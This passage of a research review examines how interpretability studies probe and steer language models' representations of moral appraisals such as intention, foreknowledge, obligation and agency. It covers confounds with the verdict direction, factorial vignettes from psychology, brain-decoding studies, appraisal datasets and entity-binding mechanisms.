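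An example in two dimensions shows what can go wrong. Let the intention probe have weights (1, 0) and the obligation probe (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that the model's readiness to answer "high" also grows along (0.6, 0.8), which makes this the verdict direction. The overlap between obligation and intention is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) from (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. A push of length 1 then changes the three scores as follows:

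| Direction of the push | Intention score | Obligation score | Verdict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention, (1, 0) | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Obligation, (0.6, 0.8) | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Obligation with intention removed, (0, 1) | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

In the last row, the subtraction makes the obligation direction look more specific than it is. Steering along it raises obligation and makes the verdict harsher without changing intention, as theories of blame predict. But the cleaned direction still has a cosine of 0.8 with the verdict direction, so steering "obligation" may simply push the answer towards "high" without involving any judgment about duty.

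In most collections of stories, agents who had a duty to prevent the harm also receive more blame. Just before the model answers, its hidden state must contain the coming verdict in some form. A probe trained there on obligation labels could easily score well above chance by detecting the verdict, and steering along its weights will then change the verdict whether or not the model represents duty. Yu and colleagues train probes and steer at this point, and their formula removes overlap with the other four dimensions but not with the verdict. They acknowledge that the subtraction removes only what the other probes capture and does not make the dimensions independent. Tak and colleagues likewise subtract appraisals only from one another when they steer a model towards naming a different emotion, and they acknowledge that appraisals may merely correlate with emotions or even result from them.

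The verdict must therefore be controlled for separately. The simplest way is to train a probe for it on the same hidden states and include the probe's weights in W. In the example, this leaves (0, 0), so there is no direction to steer along. That would show only that obligation and the verdict can't be told apart in these hidden states, not that the model lacks an appraisal of obligation.

A third dimension would make it possible to distinguish obligation from the verdict. Let intention be (1, 0, 0), the verdict (0.6, 0.8, 0) and obligation (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Removing both intention and the verdict from obligation leaves (0, 0, 0.48), or (0, 0, 1) after rescaling. A push in this direction changes neither the intention score nor the verdict score at the layer where it is applied. If the model's final answer still becomes harsher, later layers must have turned something other than the verdict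 into blame, and obligation is a much better candidate. The push has to come early enough for later layers to act on it. At the very end of the model, a push with the verdict direction removed is almost guaranteed to leave the answer unchanged.

Subtracting the overlap between the obligation and verdict directions could remove part of the real effect, since the two may overlap because the model derives blame from obligation. A positive result after the subtraction is therefore more informative than a negative one. Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by training the obligation probe on stories with the same verdict but different duties, so that the probe can't use the verdict to detect obligation.

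Other confounds need to be controlled for in the same way. Xu and colleagues found that models gave less consistent answers when a deontology probe and a utilitarianism probe confidently disagreed, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. Conflicting moral considerations might make a model's answers less consistent, but hard questions could cause both the disagreement and the inconsistency, and Xu and colleagues had not controlled for difficulty. Steering along the probes' directions changed the models' preference for option A or option B but did not improve their ethical accuracy, so an experiment that counted only changed answers would have recorded an effect.

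Changing the question is a good way to detect a direction that merely favours a particular answer. If a push along the obligation direction makes the model answer "high" when asked how much to blame the soldier, it should make the model answer "low" when asked how excusable the soldier's conduct was. A direction that only favours the word "high" would raise both answers. The push should also make the model more likely to say that the soldier had a duty to refuse, but not that the soldier knew about the workers. The path model also predicts that strengthening obligation will raise blame a good deal when the agent caused the harm unintentionally, and hardly at all when the agent caused it on purpose. A general push towards blame would not produce this difference.

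## Stories that separate the dimensions

To tell whether a probe detects intention or foreknowledge, researchers need stories in which an agent has one without the other. Ordinary text contains few such stories. People who want to hurt someone usually expect to succeed, and often do, so intention, foreknowledge and harm mostly occur together.

Suppose a researcher collects 100 stories from the news. In 45 of them the agent wanted the harm and expected it, in another 45 the agent neither wanted nor expected it, and in the last 10 the agent expected it without wanting it. A probe that detects only whether the agent expected the harm would seem to detect whether the agent wanted it. It would be right about all 45 agents who wanted the harm and 45 of the 55 who did not, for a balanced accuracy of 91%. The collection has no stories in which the agent wanted the harm but did not expect it. With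 25 stories of each of the four kinds, the same probe would score 50%.

Ordinary text also leaves out much of what blame depends on. Zhan and colleagues had two linguistics students rate 241 Reddit posts about Covid-19 on 24 appraisal dimensions. The students chose "not mentioned" about 80% of the time for fairness, consistency with social norms and consistency with the narrator's own values, and the researchers dropped these three dimensions from the analysis.

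### Crossing belief with outcome

Psychologists avoid these problems by writing the stories themselves. A factorial vignette is a fixed text with a few slots, and the researcher writes a version for every combination of options. Two slots with two options each make four versions, and three make eight.

We can turn the artillery story into a small set of this kind. In every version, a platoon leader orders a strike on building A. One slot states who the platoon leader believes is inside, and the other states what happens. The blame ratings below are invented, and the last two columns show the output of two imaginary probes.

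| Belief about A | What happens | Blame (1–7) | Probe for expected harm | Probe for false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers are inside | The strike injures workers | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Workers are inside | A is empty and nobody is hurt | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A is empty | The strike injures workers | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A is empty | A is empty and nobody is hurt | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The effect of belief on blame is the average of the first two ratings minus the average of the last two:

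(6 + 5)/2 − (3 + 1)/2 = 3.5

The effect of the outcome compares the two versions with injuries to the two without:

(6 + 3)/2 − (5 + 1)/2 = 1.5

The interaction is the difference that the outcome makes under one belief minus the difference it makes under the other:

(6 − 5) − (3 − 1) = −1

In these ratings, then, a bad outcome adds less blame when the platoon leader already expected it.

The same calculations apply to a probe's output. The probe for expected harm has a belief effect of 1 and an outcome effect of 0, as it should. A probe that had instead learned the verdict would vary with both, as the blame ratings do. The probe for false belief has no belief or outcome effect, only an interaction. But if the researcher had written only the two versions with injuries, this probe would separate them perfectly, because the platoon leader's belief is true in one and false in the other. The researcher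 could then mistake it for a probe for foreknowledge.

Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, scanned people's brains while giving them stories with this structure. *Mind attribution is for morality* (Young and Waytz, 2013) retells a typical pair. In one story, Grace finds a container of sugar wrongly labelled "toxic", spoons some into a co-worker's coffee, and nothing happens. In the other, the container holds poison but is labelled "sugar", and the co-worker dies. Almost everyone judges the failed poisoning to be morally worse than the fatal accident.

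Brain activity in the scans depended on both factors in a similar way. The right temporo-parietal junction (RTPJ), a region above and behind the right ear, is involved in thinking about other people's beliefs. It was active during all four kinds of story and responded most to failed attempts, in which the agent's belief is the only thing to condemn.

The stories about Grace still do not separate two appraisals, what she believes and what she wants. Someone who puts what she thinks is poison into a colleague's cup presumably wants to harm the colleague, so the sentence about Grace's belief also implies a desire.

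### Wrongness follows the mind, blame also follows the outcome

In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) separated belief from desire. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding with a partner in a sculpture class. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn it, and whether the partner gets burned or lets go in time. Cushman wrote eight such stories with eight versions each, 64 in total. Each participant read one version of each story and answered one type of question on a seven-point scale, with 160 participants per question. The table shows what share of the variability in average judgments each factor explained.

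| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief matters most for every question, but the outcome matters about seven times as much for blame as for wrongness. Asking a language model only whether an act was wrong would therefore tell us little about how it assigns blame. The exact percentages are only a rough guide, because they describe averages over at least ten people per version, which hide most individual disagreement. The outcome might also have a larger share in stories with deaths and near misses.

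Belief and desire affected blame about as much when nobody was hurt as when someone was, which surprised Cushman. If an agent has to cause harm before anyone blames them, belief and desire should make no difference without harm. Interactions between the factors also explained almost none of the variation in the blame ratings. This pattern looks more like a sum of the factors than a branching path. It does not test the fork in the path model, though, because Cushman did not vary obligation or the capacity to prevent the harm.

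In a further experiment, Cushman replaced the harmless ending with one in which the partner lets go of Jenny's metal, picks up a different hot piece and gets burned. Whether Jenny caused the burn now explained 56% of the variability in blame, while her belief explained only 25%. Her belief affected blame more when she had caused the burn. The corresponding figures for wrongness barely changed. Oddly, people blamed a would-be attacker less when something else hurt the victim than when the victim was unhurt.

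Cushman's explanation is that people make moral judgments in two ways at once. They start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and they also start from an act and consider the state of mind of the person who did it. When the partner burns herself on other metal, Jenny didn't cause the burn, so the first process lowers the blame. When there is no burn, there is no harm to trace, and the judgment depends on Jenny's state of mind. It would be more informative if a language model showed the same odd pattern on new stories than if it judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents, because many simple rules would also predict the second result.

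Even a complete set of stories does not fully separate the appraisals, because readers draw conclusions that the text leaves open. Young and Waytz report that people judge Grace's belief that the powder was sugar to be less reasonable when her co-worker dies than when nothing happens. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, call this "backwards inference" from outcome to mind. It is a particular problem for foreknowledge, which covers both what an agent knew and what the agent should have foreseen. If a probe's output rises after a bad outcome, it may match what readers conclude but not what the text states. Researchers need to label the stories for both to know which error, if any, the probe is making.

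### Decoding the same appraisals from brains

Neuroscientists have used stories like these to look for appraisals in people, much as researchers now do in language models. Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions*, scanned 53 adults in three experiments while they read about intentional and accidental harms. The researchers split each person's scans into two halves and found the pattern of activity for each kind of harm in each half. If a brain region distinguishes the two kinds of harm, its pattern for accidents in one half should resemble its pattern for accidents in the other half more than it resembles the pattern for intentional harms.

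Of the four regions they examined, only the RTPJ passed this test. Across the three experiments, its patterns for the same kind of harm had an average correlation of 0.96, and its patterns for different kinds had one of 0.81, on a transformed scale that can exceed 1. The difference is modest but reliable, and finding it depended on choosing regions in advance, because a search of the whole brain in all 53 people found only one small area elsewhere. Among the 29 people with usable moral ratings, those with more distinct patterns also made a larger distinction between intentional and accidental harms in their judgments (a correlation of 0.6).

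The label "intentional" is imprecise. In one story, the reader either "had no idea" or "definitely knew" about a cousin's peanut allergy. The two versions differ in foreknowledge, and the intention to harm has to be inferred from that.

The pattern might also reflect the verdict, since people blame intentional harms far more than accidental ones. Koster-Hale and colleagues think it reflects one input to moral judgment. The third experiment supports this view, because the patterns still differed when participants only answered true-or-false questions about the stories, although they may have judged the agents anyway. But the RTPJ patterns did not distinguish failed attempts from neutral acts. A general representation of harmful intent should have done so, and so should a representation of the verdict, because people condemn failed attempts. The researchers infer that the representation is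 fairly specific to intent in cases of actual harm, but the method may have been too insensitive to detect a difference between failed attempts and neutral acts.

Other evidence suggests that people use the information in the RTPJ when they make moral judgments. Young and Waytz describe experiments in which magnetic pulses disrupted this region. Participants then relied less on the beliefs of the person they were judging and more on the outcome, and they judged failed attempts to do harm more leniently. Disrupting the RTPJ is roughly like erasing a direction from a model's hidden states, though it affects a whole region instead of one pattern.

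A language model could represent a character's belief without using it in moral judgment, as young children can. Five-year-olds understand false beliefs, since they can predict that someone will look for an object where that person last saw it, even after it has been moved. Yet they judge a person who mistakes poison for sugar as harshly as one who poisons on purpose, and children fully forgive accidents only from about age seven.

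In *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*, Skerry and Saxe (2015) studied many appraisals together using 200 short stories, each written to suggest one of 20 emotions. In one, an airline loses Caitlin's luggage and refuses to compensate her. Online participants picked the intended emotion 65% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. Other participants rated the stories on 38 features taken from appraisal theory, such as whether someone had caused the situation intentionally. A classifier that used only these ratings identified the emotion in new stories 57% of the time, nearly as often as people did. It was less accurate when it used ratings of six basic emotions, or of pleasantness and arousal.

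Skerry and Saxe then scanned 22 people reading the stories and checked whether emotions with similar appraisals also produced similar brain activity. In two parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, the rank correlations between the two sets of similarities were 0.28 and 0.21. The appraisal features matched the brain activity better than either the simpler sets of emotion ratings or the words in the stories did.

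This is good evidence that appraisals as a group capture something about how people represent others' emotions, but much weaker evidence about any one appraisal. Caitlin's story combines unfairness, lack of control and another party's responsibility, and the comparison used all 38 features together. A brain region could therefore match the overall arrangement without representing intention.

### Collections for language models

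Researchers who study language models need more text than a typical psychology experiment provides. The largest source of appraisal ratings is crowd-enVENT (Troiano and colleagues, 2023), in which people describe events in their own lives and rate how they appraised them. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) uses 6,420 of these descriptions, including 1,200 with ratings from five people each, on 21 dimensions. The paper also tests models on Skerry and Saxe's stories. Such collections vary widely in wording, but they describe ordinary events in which the dimensions overlap, so they are better for training a probe than for showing what it has learned.

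MoCa, another collection from 2023, brings together stories from cognitive-science papers and annotates each with the factors that the original researchers were studying. Because these factors vary by design, MoCa is better suited to separating them, but its stories come from published work that a model may have seen in training.

Forum posts offer many real disputes about blame. For *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021) collected 22,795 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top-voted comment after 18 hours decides the verdict, which went against the writer in 40.3% of the posts. The posts have no labels for intention, foreknowledge or duty, and they give only the writer's side.

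Zhou and colleagues studied whether grammar affects blame. Writers were the subject of 45.8% of the passives in posts where the verdict favoured them, and 37.4% where it did not. The researchers had expected the reverse, because earlier laboratory work had found that victims seem more responsible when they are the subject of a passive sentence, as in "X was threatened by Y". Writers judged to be in the wrong also appeared slightly more often as the one doing something, at 50.2% of such roles against 48.2%.

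These differences are statistically clear but of little use for predicting verdicts. A linear classifier given only the length of a post scored 0.53, where 1 is perfect and always choosing the more common verdict scores 0.37. Adding the passives left the score at 0.53, and adding information about who did what to whom raised it to 0.54. A classifier that used the words and word pairs scored 0.62.

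The grammar may not influence readers at all. People who have been wronged have more to report about what others did to them, and Zhou and colleagues point out that writers who feel guilty may describe events differently. The more immediate concern for someone training a probe is that posts favouring the writer were also longer, averaging 384 tokens against 333, so a probe for blame could score above chance on this forum just by detecting length.

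### Telltale words

Writing stories for an experiment removes some of these cues but can introduce stronger ones, such as "had no idea" for every ignorant agent and "definitely knew" for every informed one. In their second and third experiments, Koster-Hale and colleagues kept the sentence the same and changed its content, so that Steve believes the ground beef is either safe or rotten. This is better, although "rotten" is unpleasant in any story. They also used different participants in each experiment and analysed each one separately. The region therefore distinguished the harms under several kinds of wording, but nobody tested whether a pattern learned from one kind would work on another, which is easy to test with a language model.

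The artillery story allows a stricter control with four versions, in which the platoon leader believes the workers are in A or B and orders a strike on A or B. The platoon leader can foresee harm only when the two locations match. Each belief sentence and each order therefore appears equally often with the labels "foreseeable" and "unforeseeable". A classifier that adds up weights for separate words can get at most three of the four versions right. A probe that gets all four right on new stories must be using hidden states that combine the belief with the order.

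Small sets also make memorization easier, since a linear probe with 4,096 weights can almost always fit any labelling of Cushman's 64 stories. Training on seven of the eight settings and testing on the eighth is fairer than holding out a few versions of each story, because versions of the same story repeat phrases about what Jenny wants and thinks.

### Stories the model may already know

Famous vignettes also carry a risk of contamination, meaning that a language model may have seen the stories and their results in training. Cushman put his full set of scenarios online, and psychologists have retold Grace's story many times, often next to the results. A model trained on this material could excuse Grace for the accident because it has learned that people do, without working out what she believed. Similarly, a probe trained on the published stories may seem to detect a character's ignorance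 when it only detects that the model recognizes the "accident" version.

Changing the names and objects helps, but the plot may still be familiar, so changing a fact that matters is a better check. If the container labelled "sugar" now holds sugar and the co-worker drinks the coffee safely, a model that still describes a fatal accident is relying on memory. Researchers can also compare published stories with new ones of the same structure, if the two sets are equally clear. Asking the model to continue a vignette from its first half can reveal word-for-word memorization, but a model that fails to do so may still remember the gist. Newly written stories avoid most of the problem until someone publishes them, and Yu and colleagues constructed their own for this kind of test.

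### Whose appraisal is the label?

The people who wrote the descriptions in crowd-enVENT know what they intended, but readers have to infer it from a sentence or two. A probe trained on the writers' ratings may fail because the text doesn't contain the information needed to predict them. Readers' ratings avoid this problem but include the readers' own assumptions. Guilt depends on how people appraise their own conduct, whereas blaming someone else depends on the observer's appraisal, so readers' ratings are usually better for studying blame.

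Readers also disagree. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, the two trained annotators both rated 40 of the posts, and their scores differed by an average of 1.7 points on a nine-point scale. Averaging ratings hides this disagreement, so a probe fitted to averages cannot show whether the model represents one reader's view or a range of views. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* found that models came reasonably close to people's average ratings but did poorly at matching how much the ratings varied.

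Experts and the public may mean different things by "intentional". Cushman notes that, on a standard philosophical definition, an outcome is intentional only if the agent both desired and foresaw it. Ordinary people often require only foresight when the act is blameworthy, as in the Knobe effect. The two groups disagree about Jenny when she expects to burn her partner but does not want to, and a quarter of Cushman's stories have this combination of belief and desire. A probe that perfectly matched the public's usage would correctly classify all 16 stories that the philosophical definition counts as intentional and 32 of the 48 that it does not. Its balanced accuracy against the philosophers' labels would be 83%, with every error due to the difference in definitions. Labelling belief and desire separately avoids choosing between the two definitions.

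## Who caused the event

People need a view about who or what caused the injuries before they can blame the general, the platoon leader or the soldier. Appraisal theorists call this judgment agency, and they usually sort the answers into oneself, another person and circumstances. The shell is the physical cause of the injuries, but agency concerns the people whose actions led to it being fired. If a faulty part had made the gun fire by itself, the cause would be circumstances. Agency also differs from responsibility, since a person can cause damage during a seizure without being responsible for it.

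Agency also depends on point of view. A guilty soldier sees the strike as their own act, while an angry worker sees it as someone else's. An observer who assigns blame must also distinguish between other people, because the general, the platoon leader and the soldier are all "another person". Researchers have mostly studied these two distinctions separately. Studies of emotion have looked for self-agency and other-agency in language models, while studies of binding have asked how a model keeps track of which person goes with which fact.

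### What the words give away

Simple text classifiers can predict agency fairly well. *Happy Together* (Rajendran, Zhang and Abdul-Mageed, 2019) used 10,560 short descriptions of happy moments, each labeled yes or no for whether the writer had agency. "I ate a delicious dinner with my husband" is labeled yes, and a son's good exam result is labeled no. Always answering yes is right about 73.8% of the time. A linear classifier that used only words and short word sequences reached 83.8%, and the best neural network reached 88.0%, so the linear classifier achieved about 70% of the network's improvement over always answering yes.

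The first words often name the person who acted, as in "I ate" and "my son got". Some of the labels are a little odd. For example, a writer who read an email about a $3 bonus is labeled as having agency, although someone else gave the bonus. Because the collection contains only happy moments, it covers credit but not blame. Still, it shows how high a text-only baseline for agency can be. Tak and colleagues, whose study of agency inside language models is the most detailed, do not compare their probes with such a baseline.

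### From appraisals to emotions in ten models

Tak and colleagues tested ten models from five families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on first-person descriptions of events from crowd-enVENT. The task was to name the writer's emotion. The prompt gave two solved examples, joy for the birth of a first child and sadness for the death of a dog. The researchers took as the answer whichever of 13 emotion words the model assigned the highest probability of coming next. The writers had also rated their appraisals of the event from 1 to 5, including other-agency, the extent to which someone else caused it. One writer who baked a strawberry cobbler felt pride and rated other-agency 1, while another whose housemate attacked them with a knife felt fear and rated it 5.

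Each model picked the writer's own label at least about 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for people who read the stories and about 7% for guessing. The rest of the study used only the stories on which the model and the writer agreed, at least 2,700 for each model.

This filter makes sense for studying how a model identifies an emotion correctly, but it discards the mistakes most relevant to agency. Guilt and shame go with self-agency, and anger goes with other-agency. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the ten models, answered "anger" for 99 of the 275 guilt stories and 120 of the 275 shame stories. After filtering, its set contained 459 anger stories, 140 guilt stories and only 6 shame stories. The later experiments on agency all used this model.

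The next step was to find where in the model the emotion is determined. Linear probes for emotion improved up to the middle layers and hardly at all after that. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, they peaked at layer 10. More flexible probes did much better than linear ones in the early layers but also peaked at layer 10, so some information about emotion is present earlier in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

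Tak and colleagues then used activation patching, copying activity at the last token from one story into another with a different emotion. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Copying the attention output transferred the emotion only in the middle layers, around layers 9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B. The feed-forward parts mattered in slightly later layers. Disabling attention beyond layer 10 made little difference, even at every token.

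Other checks are consistent with this. Layer 9 is the first at which the last token draws heavily on the emotionally important words in the story. When the researchers changed the task to naming the first word of the text, the final layers mattered most, so the middle layers are not simply where the model produces one-word answers in general. The model seems to collect the relevant information from the story at around layers 9 to 11, and its choice of emotion is mostly settled by then.

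The researchers fitted probes to the writers' ratings on six appraisal dimensions: pleasantness, unpleasantness, self-agency, other-agency, suddenness and predictability. They evaluated each probe by R², the share of the variation in ratings that it predicts in new stories. For every dimension, R² rose until about layer 10 and then levelled off.

crowd-enVENT also has ratings for whether an event conflicted with the writer's own standards or with external norms, but the researchers did not probe these. Their results therefore have no bearing on whether models represent norm violations. Even the agency labels are not entirely clean. The dataset's list of ratings, as the appendix gives it, includes "own responsibility" but not self-agency, so the two are presumably the same rating. If so, the labels mix causing an event with being responsible for it.

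### Steering other-agency

At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, Tak and colleagues pushed the hidden state along the other-agency direction, after removing its overlap with the other appraisals. They used pushes of length 1, 2 and 4. Raising other-agency made the model answer "anger" more often, and lowering it made the model answer "guilt" more often. The researchers present these shifts as bar charts, without percentages, but some of the shifts were clearly large. When they steered pleasantness and other-agency together, whole emotions disappeared from the answers:

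| Pleasantness | Other-agency | What the model answered more often |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | Raised | Joy |
| Raised | Lowered | Pride, with no joy left |
| Lowered | Raised | Anger |
| Lowered | Lowered | Guilt and fear, with no anger left |

The paper is confusing about the result in the second row. The main text says that steering on pleasantness and other-agency replaced joy with pride, but not whether each was raised or lowered, and the chart's caption links pleasant other-agency to joy. The appendix clarifies that pride replaced joy when the researchers lowered other-agency. Appraisal theory predicts this result, since people are proud of good things they brought about themselves, such as a strawberry cobbler they baked.

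The four rows look as if the model combines two appraisals to work out an emotion, but much less would be enough to produce them. Let p be the push on pleasantness and o the push on other-agency, and suppose that each emotion word has a score that changes by a simple sum:

joy: p + o
pride: p − o
anger: −p + o
guilt: −p − o

Raising pleasantness by 1 and lowering other-agency by 1 changes pride by +2, joy and guilt by 0, and anger by −2. The other three rows work the same way. The two directions therefore favour the right words, but the model may not have judged who caused the event.

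Lowering other-agency increased guilt, which appraisal theory predicts only if self-agency is high. If no other person caused a bad event, the cause may be oneself, which should lead to guilt, or circumstances, which should lead to sadness. But the researchers' formula removes from the other-agency direction whatever it shares with the other appraisals. If self-agency was among those appraisals, the intervention did not change the self-agency probe's output at that layer, and guilt increased anyway. Perhaps self-agency was already high in many of the stories, which are mostly about the writers' own lives. Or the direction may separate "anger" from "guilt" without involving a judgment about cause.

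Steering self-agency would help decide between these explanations. In their introduction, Tak and colleagues give the example of raising self-agency to turn sadness into guilt, but they report steering results only for pleasantness, other-agency and predictability. They also do not compare the appraisal directions with random directions of the same length.

### Does the direction carry agency?

The results vary by layer, and the variation is hard to interpret. Tak and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the weights of appraisal probes and emotion probes at each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The pattern was psychologically plausible throughout, but the similarity was strongest in the early layers and fell to nearly zero by the last. They conclude that appraisals provide a foundation for emotions and that the two separate in later layers.

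The resemblance in the early layers is weak evidence, because the appraisal probes also work worst there. Angry writers tend to give high ratings for other-agency. If the word "rude" is common in their stories, it will raise the weights of both the anger probe and the other-agency probe, whether or not the model represents who caused the event. Pushing along the appraisal directions in these layers did not give sensible results either. With strong pushes, raising pleasantness reduced joy and pride.

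In the last layers, by contrast, the probes read the appraisals about as well as they ever do, but pushing along the directions has little effect on the answer, so an appraisal can be easy to decode even when it no longer matters to the output. The middle layers are the only ones where the probes work reasonably well and the pushes also change the emotion as the theory predicts. This is a plausible place for appraisals to affect the answer, since layer 9 comes just before the model settles on it. But adding an emotion's own direction also starts to work well around there, so an appraisal direction could change the emotion just because it overlaps with that emotion's direction.

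The probes may also be detecting the emotion instead of the appraisal. Suppose half the stories are about anger and half about guilt. Angry writers rate other-agency 4.5 on average and guilty writers 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A probe that detects only the emotion, and outputs the average rating for it, has an R² of

1.5² / (1.5² + 1²) = 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.69

That would look like a good probe for agency. These numbers are invented, but the filter makes the problem more likely because it keeps only stories where the model's answer matches the writer's emotion. By the middle layers, the hidden state already contains the answer the model is about to give, and that answer carries a lot of information about the ratings.

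The low cosines in the last layers are some evidence against this explanation, since a probe that relied on the emotion should have similar weights to the emotion probe. They don't rule it out, because a hidden state can carry the same information along several directions. A more direct test would use only the anger stories. If the probe still predicts which writers gave higher ratings for other-agency, it must be detecting more than the emotion. The steering results also come from a single model that is very small by current standards.

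### Asking models about accountability

Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, tested whether models use agency when they reason in words about emotions. Their stories adapt the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each choose to cooperate or to betray the other, and are set in a television game show, a business deal and a romantic relationship. The researchers varied the players' choices, whether the main character considered the result fair, and whom the character held accountable. With three rewordings of each story, they had 432 prompts, which they gave to four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and OpenAI's o3-mini.

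The models chose the emotion that appraisal theory predicts in 52.0% to 57.9% of cases, compared with 16.7% for random guessing among six emotions. But Yeo and Jaidka found that accountability had minimal influence on the models' ratings of how strongly the character would feel each emotion. The ratings depended mainly on the outcome and on fairness. Some models, particularly Gemma, gave high anger ratings whenever the story mentioned unfairness, regardless of what the players had done.

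The researchers also reversed the task. They told the models only what the character felt and asked them to rate the character's appraisals, including how accountable the character and the other player each were. Anger should go with a high accountability rating for the other player, and regret with a high rating for the character. An F value compares how much the ratings differ between emotions with how much they vary within each emotion. It is around 1 if the emotions do not really differ, and with six emotions and 150 prompts it has to exceed about 2.3 to be statistically significant. For Llama 3.1 8B, F was 1.14 for the other player's accountability and 1.78 for the character's own. The emotion explained only about 4% and 6% of the variation in these ratings, respectively.

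The other three models' ratings differed between emotions, but Yeo and Jaidka found that the models still struggled to match emotions with the appropriate appraisals. All four models were better at rating whether the outcome helped the character's goals. For example, o3-mini's rating was 2.0 points higher for joy than for anger.

These results may not mean that the models have little grasp of agency, because the Prisoner's Dilemma is a hard test of it. When one player cooperates and the other betrays, both have contributed to the result, so the character could reasonably be angry at the betrayal or regret having trusted the other player. The six emotions also leave out guilt, which is among the clearest signs that someone sees a bad event as their own doing. The questions were also about accountability, which is closer to responsibility than to cause.

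In one study, steering a hidden state along the other-agency direction changes the emotion a good deal, but in the other, stating explicitly who was accountable changes the emotion ratings very little. The studies used different models and different questions, so both findings may be right. But if the same model responds strongly to steering and weakly to the text, the steering may be larger than any change a story would produce, or the direction may not represent who was accountable. Steering and rewriting the same stories in the same model would show which explanation is right.

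### Which person did it?

Judging blame requires more than self-agency and other-agency, as a story about an escaped dog shows. In one version, Ana left the gate open and Ben filled the water bowl. In the other, Ben left the gate open and Ana filled the bowl. Suppose a model represented the story as four numbers, one each for "Ana", "Ben", "left the gate open" and "filled the bowl", with a 1 for each that appears. Both versions would be (1, 1, 1, 1). A probe could detect from these numbers that a person caused the escape, but not which one. Linking each person to the right facts is known as the binding problem.

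Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found a way in which models solve simple cases of it. In their main task, the model read, for example, that Alice lives in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, and then had to say which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds a kind of tag to the hidden states of things that belong together:

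state at a name = content of the name + name tag k
state at a country = content of the country + country tag k

Here k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose tag matches Bob's. The tags do not depend on the names or countries, so the model can use the same tags for any pair.

The researchers tested this in LLaMA 30B by swapping the tags. They estimated the difference between the two country tags by averaging over many sentences, then added it to the hidden state for France and subtracted it from the one for Thailand. If the proposal is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Accuracy on the original facts fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second. Swapping the name tags instead had the same effect. Swapping both should restore the original pairs,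 and accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. When the researchers used random vectors instead of the tag differences, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above throughout.

This is stronger evidence than most steering experiments provide, because general damage to the model would not produce the precise double exchange that was predicted. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, and tags from one task also worked in others. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method, so tagging is common but not universal.

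Assigning blame takes more inference than matching people to countries. The sentences about Alice and Bob state each person's one country directly, but in the artillery story all three people contributed to the injuries in different ways, and a reader has to infer how much each contribution mattered. It is an open question whether a model attaches "caused it" to a person with the same kind of tag as "lives in France", or works out the causal role only when asked about it.

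Later research suggests that binding depends partly on the order in which a text introduces things. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identifies a part of the hidden state that mainly encodes this order, and changing that part changes which attribute a model assigns to which entity. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks, finds that lookup by position works well at the beginning and end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. Models compensate with two other mechanisms, one that uses the identity of the other item in the pair and one that uses a more direct pointer to the answer.

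The artillery story introduces the general first, then the platoon leader, who probably deserves the most blame, and then the soldier. Three people may be too few for the order to matter, but if every story uses the same order, a probe could learn to detect the second person mentioned instead of the person who chose the building. Researchers can prevent this by varying the order in which the story introduces the three people while keeping their actions the same.

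Even the more basic question of who acted on whom can be hard to answer from a model's hidden states. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences that differed in grammar or in who acted on whom. People judge how similar such sentences are by who did what. In four language models, the overall similarity of the hidden states followed grammar instead, and there was little evidence of the roles in any subset of the hidden units. But some attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention, reliably distinguished the roles regardless of grammar. The information may thus be present in a model but only weakly reflected in its hidden states.

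The grammatical agent is not always the most important cause either. In "the soldier fired the shell", the soldier is the agent and the platoon leader does not appear. A model that blamed whoever was the subject of the most violent verb would blame the soldier most.

The token a probe reads also matters. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines texts in which objects move between seven boxes. In Llama 3.1 70B, the hidden state at the final token did not contain a full record of what was in every box. If the same holds for people in a story, a probe at the end of the artillery story may fail to find who knew what, even though the model can retrieve it when a question names the soldier. Ordinary accuracy is also misleading here. Most objects are not in any given box, so a probe that always answers "no" would score well, and the same could happen with a collection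 of stories if most characters are bystanders.

Tak and colleagues could largely avoid these problems because each of their descriptions has one narrator, whose emotion the model has to name. Work on blame cannot avoid them, since a probe would need to recover a complete statement, such as "the platoon leader chose building A", and not just the presence of a choice somewhere in the story. Feng and Steinhardt, with Stuart Russell, have since worked on "propositional probes", which aim to read out such statements.

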